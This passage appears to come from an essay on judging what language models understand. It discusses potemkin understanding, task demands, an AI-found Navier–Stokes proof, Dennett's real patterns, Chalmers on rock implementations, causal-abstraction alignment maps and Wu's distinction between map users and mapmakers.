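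Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the problem was partly in how the models reported their confidence, since their probabilities contained useful information that their ordinary explanations left out. The researchers chose the wording, so the result doesn't show that the models could report their confidence unaided.

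Better estimates of the models' accuracy didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so even when they knew an answer was doubtful, they often didn't know a better one. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

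### Potemkin understanding

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why such inferences work for people and whether they work for models. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a good exam can catch each common misunderstanding.

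An interpretation of a concept is a rule that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid. Let *f* be a person's or model's interpretation, and let *f\** be the correct one. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions that a person answers entirely correctly only if *f* = *f\**. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the whole keystone set correctly but *f* ≠ *f\**. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

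A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose the keystone set is just the definition:

| | Definition given | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | 5-7-5 | yes | no |
| Person with the wrong number | 5-8-5 | no | yes |
| Model with potemkin understanding | 5-7-5 | yes | yes |

Asking for the definition distinguishes the person who understands from the person who doesn't, but it doesn't distinguish the model from the person who understands. A test built for people is therefore guaranteed to work for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

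In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, then appeared to recognise that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers had it classify examples, write its own example and edit an existing one:

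| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. But the post mistakenly halves all three error rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled.

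The models might have had a consistent but slightly wrong idea of each concept, in which case they wouldn't contradict themselves. To test this, the researchers had models write examples and non-examples, then judge them in a separate conversation. Models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time on average, from about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini to 32 per cent for GPT-4o.

Models also contradicted themselves when they wrote, answered and graded new questions. Claude correctly defined second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Its answer, third cousins, was correct because the two people are great-grandchildren of two brothers, but Claude marked it wrong when asked to grade it.

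### What the potemkin rates leave out

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. They argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, and support this with selected examples. The LessWrong post replies that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Without a human error rate, the experiment can't show that the pattern is specific to models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*, the bias of comparing other minds with an inflated picture of human competence. People failed on half of the altered false-belief stories, which is a reason to take this bias seriously.

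Some tasks also tested more than the concept. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a passage about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In psychology, it had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on every game theory concept they had defined correctly, but extra requirements on the numbers may have caused some of these failures. Each model also wrote only one example per concept.

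The psychology examples came from 40 Reddit posts, which experts had labelled according to whether the writer showed a given bias. Judging this is more subjective than judging whether a strategy in a game is dominant. DeepSeek R1 got 9 per cent of the game theory classifications wrong but 41 per cent of the psychology ones, so the subjective labels may have inflated the overall error rate. The psychology labels can't explain all the errors, though, because the seven models also got between 20 and 33 per cent of the literary classifications wrong.

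*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models, which are better at judging whether an answer is acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers themselves. On the simplest tasks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus had judging accuracies of 0.93 to 0.96, but their listing scores were 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively. Both models had a large gap on tasks involving code. The models were tested with reasoning switched off, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use.

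### When the test hides the ability

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a wrong answer that a model lacks an ability. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), people can underestimate models by overlooking obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, or by dismissing a method as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one.

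Developmental psychologists call such obstacles *task demands*. For example, infants can look towards a named object months before they can say its name. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none fine-tuned to follow instructions.

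One test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The researchers either asked the models which sentence was more grammatical or checked which one they gave a higher probability. The models generally did better by the second method. Some were close to chance when asked directly, even though their probabilities favoured the grammatical sentences. Their knowledge of grammar affected their predictions, but they couldn't report it under that prompt.

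Hu and Frank also compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a model gives "$1.50" a probability of 4 per cent and "$3" 2 per cent, with the rest spread over other continuations. It would pass a forced choice between the two prices, but when it writes its own answer, it would give the right one only 4 per cent of the time.

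As models got larger, the gap between easier and harder formats shrank significantly for grammar, word prediction and completing patterns of digits. It also shrank for the fourth area, the price puzzles and similar problems, but not significantly. In two of the four areas, the researchers also tested one model at ten points during training, and the ability showed up earlier in the easier format. A researcher who uses only the harder format could therefore think that an ability appears suddenly in large models when smaller ones already have part of it.

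An easier format can also exaggerate an ability. On the price puzzles, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they strongly preferred unusual answers to both, so this is weak evidence of hidden reasoning. Neither choosing an answer nor producing one is always the fairer test. Hu and Frank also cite a study in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tempting.

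People may also distrust an algorithm they have seen perform well. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. In studies from 2019, consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they considered subjective. These studies predate chatbots, but they are evidence against a general tendency to overrate machines.

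### The Navier–Stokes proof

Arguments about missing world models can also lead people to underestimate AI. In 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge took the experiment with the orbit network to mean that AI models were not ready to make scientific discoveries. The implied reasoning was that a system that predicts well without learning the underlying law can't produce new knowledge. In September 2026, an AI system solved a famous mathematical problem, which tests this reasoning.

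The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest, the force on it is smooth and its energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reported the result and the formal check.

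The proof refutes any argument that language models can't solve major open problems in mathematics because they lack a world model. Either they can have the world models they need, or they can solve these problems without them. The proof doesn't refute a claim limited to the models of 2025, or the narrower argument that models without a world model can't infer laws from observations, since the agents started from equations that people had already written down.

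OpenAI's staff helped by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work of two mathematicians on a similar problem, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. These facts affect how much credit the model deserves, but not whether the proof is correct.

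OpenAI's account describes the agents' instructions, tools and output, but not the underlying model's activations. It therefore doesn't show whether the model represents a moving fluid internally, manipulates equations without such a representation, or relies on what the agents write to one another. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, and those messages could have contained much of the structure they needed.

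Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

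### Performance, reliability and mechanism

How well a model does on a test, how reliable it is on related tasks and what mechanism produces its answers are separate questions. The table compares three cases:

| Case | Performance on the test | Reliability on related tasks | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi network trained on random walks | nearly 100% of turns legal | 74% of routes valid when three quarters of turns are detours | uses an internal map |
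| Models in the potemkin study | 94.2% of definitions correct | about 28% of classifications wrong | not examined |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system | proof found and checked | unknown | not examined |

A model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on another sample from the same exam. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that extending this prediction to other uses of the same concepts requires assuming that the model has no potemkin understanding. The best way to check is to test the model on the new tasks. Someone who wants a model to answer customers' emails will learn more from testing it on a sample of those emails than from its score on a law exam.

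The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the system can solve at least one extremely hard problem, but not how often it would solve others. OpenAI tried the system on all the open Millennium Prize problems, then moved agents away from the others when Navier–Stokes looked most promising. The fact that the system didn't solve the others is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

Evidence about a model's mechanism can help predict where the model will fail. For the taxi network, such evidence explained the failures on long trips. A probe that found an accurate map would not have revealed those failures, nor would an average score on ordinary routes.

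## When several world models fit the same network

Evidence about a mechanism is only as good as the description of it, and sometimes more than one description fits. For example, researchers could read both ellipses and forces from the activations of networks that predicted orbits. If two world models fit the same network, the network may really have one of them, or both may only be useful descriptions for an observer. Philosophers argued about similar questions concerning beliefs and computation long before language models existed.

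### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. With the *physical stance*, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. With the *design stance*, the observer assumes the system will do what it was built to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven. With the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, as when someone expects a chess program to protect its queen. Dennett sometimes extended this stance even to thermostats, as the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* notes.

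Dennett calls something an intentional system if the intentional stance efficiently predicts its behaviour. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his view that some computers therefore qualify, whether or not they really have beliefs.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs are more than a matter of convenience, because such predictions succeed only because they rely on a pattern in the world. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, even if nobody has found that description.

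Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The rule takes far fewer, and if nine dots break it, giving their positions adds only about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots break it, the most compact list of exceptions takes about 725 bits, so the rule still saves some space. If half of them do, the rule saves nothing and there is no longer a pattern.

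A pattern can be real even if it doesn't appear in the rules that produce it. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid switches on or off depending only on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Mathematicians have shown that such a grid can contain a working computer of roughly ten trillion cells, which could run a chess program. An observer who recognised the program could predict the next moves by thinking about chess, without calculating the state of any cell.

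Dennett also thinks that two different patterns can be equally real. In his example, Brown and Jones each predict what Ella will do from a list of beliefs they attribute to her. Their lists differ, and so do some of their predictions, but each is usually right and treats the misses as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which list gives Ella's real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejects the comparison because readings on the two scales never conflict, whereas Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself and Jones that she won't.

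Rival world models of the same network may be translations of each other, or they may make different predictions. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" as labels for game pieces, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Describing planetary motion with ellipses leads to different predictions from describing it with forces once planets disturb one another's orbits, so researchers could test which description is better.

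Researchers can also edit a network's activations, which Brown and Jones can't do to Ella. Dennett accepts that a closer look at her brain might show what she was about to do, but points out that this would mean giving up the intentional stance.

### A rock that runs any program

Looking inside a system tells us little about what it computes if an observer can find any computation they choose there. Searle (1990) argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had published a detailed argument of this kind in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) explains and criticises in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

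Take a rock and a simple program that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so an observer can give its condition in each minute a different name:

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

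The observer now defines A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under these definitions, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. The same method works for any other sequence.

Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it *would* make the right transitions in other circumstances too. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that the definitions don't cover. A program may also have states it doesn't reach on a particular run, and the table assigns nothing to them.

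Chalmers shows that this reply needs strengthening. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it would meet both demands for any program without inputs. For a program with inputs, a system that already gives the right outputs would meet them if it also kept a complete record of its inputs. Suppose a program tests whether each number it receives is prime but always outputs 0. A device that always outputs 0 and keeps a list of its inputs would count as running this program, because an observer could match each possible list to the state the program would have reached. The device does no arithmetic, so the observer would have to work out all those states.

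Chalmers therefore requires each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the system. These parts must be able to vary independently and must affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a complicated program. The Othello-GPT experiments that edited single discs tested a similar condition.

Even a condition for implementing a program that is strict enough to exclude rocks may allow several programs to fit one system. The philosopher Shagrir examines whether theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, can avoid this result.

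Searle accepted that a tighter definition would probably exclude the wall, but still held that physical states count as symbols only because an observer interprets them that way. This is partly true of Othello-GPT, whose 60 tokens stand for squares because people use them that way. But pushing its activations in a certain direction changes its next move, whatever anyone calls that direction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and let the causal role of the parts in between determine what those parts represent.

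### Any network, any algorithm

*Causal abstraction* precisely defines what it means for a network to match a program. Suppose a network reads a short text that introduces two friends, Juana and then Kristi, who find a mango. The text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the network should answer "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with the one from a text in which the giver was named first, the algorithm outputs "Kristi".

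To test whether the network uses this algorithm, the researcher makes the corresponding replacement in the network's activations. A reversible function called an *alignment map* first rewrites the activations so that some part of them corresponds to the variable. The researcher replaces that part, reverses the map and lets the network continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Researchers usually train the map to maximize it.

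Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map always exists if it can be any reversible function and five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output can result from some set of activations.
4. The network's parts can be matched to the algorithm's steps in the right order.
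5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If the activations identify the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variable from them, whether or not the network computes it. After the swap, the map can return whatever activations make the network give the required answer. The activations then play the same part as the list of inputs in Chalmers's example.

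The last assumption limits the theorem to networks that already give the right answers, but the experiments also tested networks that don't. In the task with Juana and Kristi, flexible maps reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

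Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. Earlier researchers had trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. No group of neurons corresponded to the judgement about a single pair, but rotating the activations revealed a representation of it. Sutter and colleagues found this judgement much harder to locate in the third layer than in earlier ones when they used linear maps. The difference disappeared with flexible maps, and even untrained networks scored over 80 per cent.

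### Limits on the map

Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution. Researchers with reason to think that a network stores a feature linearly can use only linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem for probes.

Testing a map on new material helps show whether it captures the network's own method, because a map that does should work for any names the network can handle. When the researchers trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a test that used only those sentences would have missed the problem.

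The Othello edits are less open to this criticism because researchers trained the probes only to read the discs, and then found that editing along the probes' directions produced the right legal moves. By contrast, training an alignment map on the edited outputs can fit it to the result that is supposed to confirm it.

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that correctly writes "the keys are" and "the key is", with an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction then changes "is" to "are", as though the model used gender to choose between singular and plural. Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion in which the edit activated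 a dormant pathway, whereas this one uses a pathway that is normally active. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Map users and mapmakers

People who agree that a network has and uses a certain world model could still disagree about what else the network can do. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places, showing which of the 15 possible connections exist. Both use the same search procedure, so both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before.

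Both systems then receive reports of all the connections in a different environment. One builds a new map from these reports, while the other keeps its old map and still answers questions about that map perfectly.

The proof that no question about the old map could have told them apart is short. Let *r* be the old map and v(r, x) the answer that the search procedure gives to question *x*. Let U(r, d) be the map a system has after receiving the reports *d*:

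mapmaker: U(r, d) = the map that d describes

map user: U(r, d) = r

Answers about the old map depend only on *r* and *v*, which are the same in both systems, so even a test with every possible question about that map would reveal nothing about *U*.

Wu's example shows that using a map perfectly doesn't guarantee the ability to make one. It would be a poor argument that any real model lacks that ability, because Wu defined the system in the example to fail. Skill with one map may still be some evidence of the ability, especially if the observer knows how the system learned.

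Being told a rule also differs from discovering it. Wu describes a system that can apply any of six rules for classifying devices once it receives the rule in words, but can't work out which rule fits a set of labelled examples, even though six well-chosen examples are enough to identify it. Wu distinguishes five kinds of attribution:

| What the evidence establishes | What an observer may attribute | What needs further evidence |
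|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations | recognising it under similar variations | learning to track something new |
| It applies a rule or structure by a method that works | answers to untested questions of the same kind | discovering the rule or structure |
| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | learning and applying what it is told | learning from examples alone |
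| It repeatedly learns from sufficient observations | learning from observations of that kind | choosing which observations to make |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned | memory under the tested conditions | longer or broader memory |

A system might keep a map without being able to make one, so these abilities need not build on one another. The Gemini 2.5 models did far better with a written-out grid than with a random walk, which illustrates the gap between using a description and learning from observations.

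The framework can also justify attributing more than the tests cover. Because Wu's search procedure examines all places one step away, then all places two steps away, and so on, it must find the shortest route on any finite map, and nobody needs to test every route. Othello-GPT has no such guarantee because its rules of thumb have exceptions. Its accuracy on random games supports only a fallible prediction that it will do well on similar games.

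Wu largely accepts Andrew Ng's reading of Othello-GPT. The edits show that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves, so Ng is right if that counts as "understanding the world" to some extent. They don't show that the trained network could infer the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember what it had learned. Training produced the board representation from lists of moves, but that is evidence about the training process, which has stopped by the time someone uses the finished network.

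### Judging attributions by their predictions

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend a pragmatic position that draws on Dennett. People can't observe understanding in one another either, but they attribute it because doing so lets them predict behaviour without knowing what happens in the brain. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore ask when it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to a language model, instead of whether its understanding is real.

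This standard is stricter than it sounds. An observer who attributed a street map to the taxi network trained on shortest routes would predict its ordinary trips well, but would wrongly expect it to find another way after a detour. That wrong prediction is enough to reject the attribution without examining the network's activations.

How a system behaves in tested situations is a weaker guide to how it will behave in untested ones. Blockhead, the machine that looks up every reply, seems intelligent until the conversation goes beyond its stored answers. Someone who knew how it worked could predict that failure. A pragmatist therefore has good reason to want internal evidence, because it improves predictions. That evidence must also pass a predictive test, since a flexible alignment map can match the desired algorithm even to a network with random weights.

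The two approaches disagree when different mechanisms produce the same behaviour in every situation an observer cares about. Dennett thinks it can then be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest description. For someone who only wants legal Othello moves, it hardly matters whether the network uses an internal board. But claims about explicit access depend on the mechanism, such as whether a model's description of a city comes from its internal map or from memorised text. A pragmatist who also wants to predict the effects of edits would have to distinguish these mechanisms too.

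Simplicity also affects what counts as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that if a network almost follows an algorithm, a more complicated algorithm that includes all its errors will fit it better. Under that description, the network never makes a mistake. Othello-GPT misrepresents a disc only if observers describe it as tracking the board and accept that this description has exceptions. Dennett says that how many exceptions to tolerate depends partly on how dangerous errors are. The taxi network trained on random walks has a map accurate enough to explain nearly all its ordinary trips, but anyone relying on the network for long trips would also need to know how often it loses track of its location.
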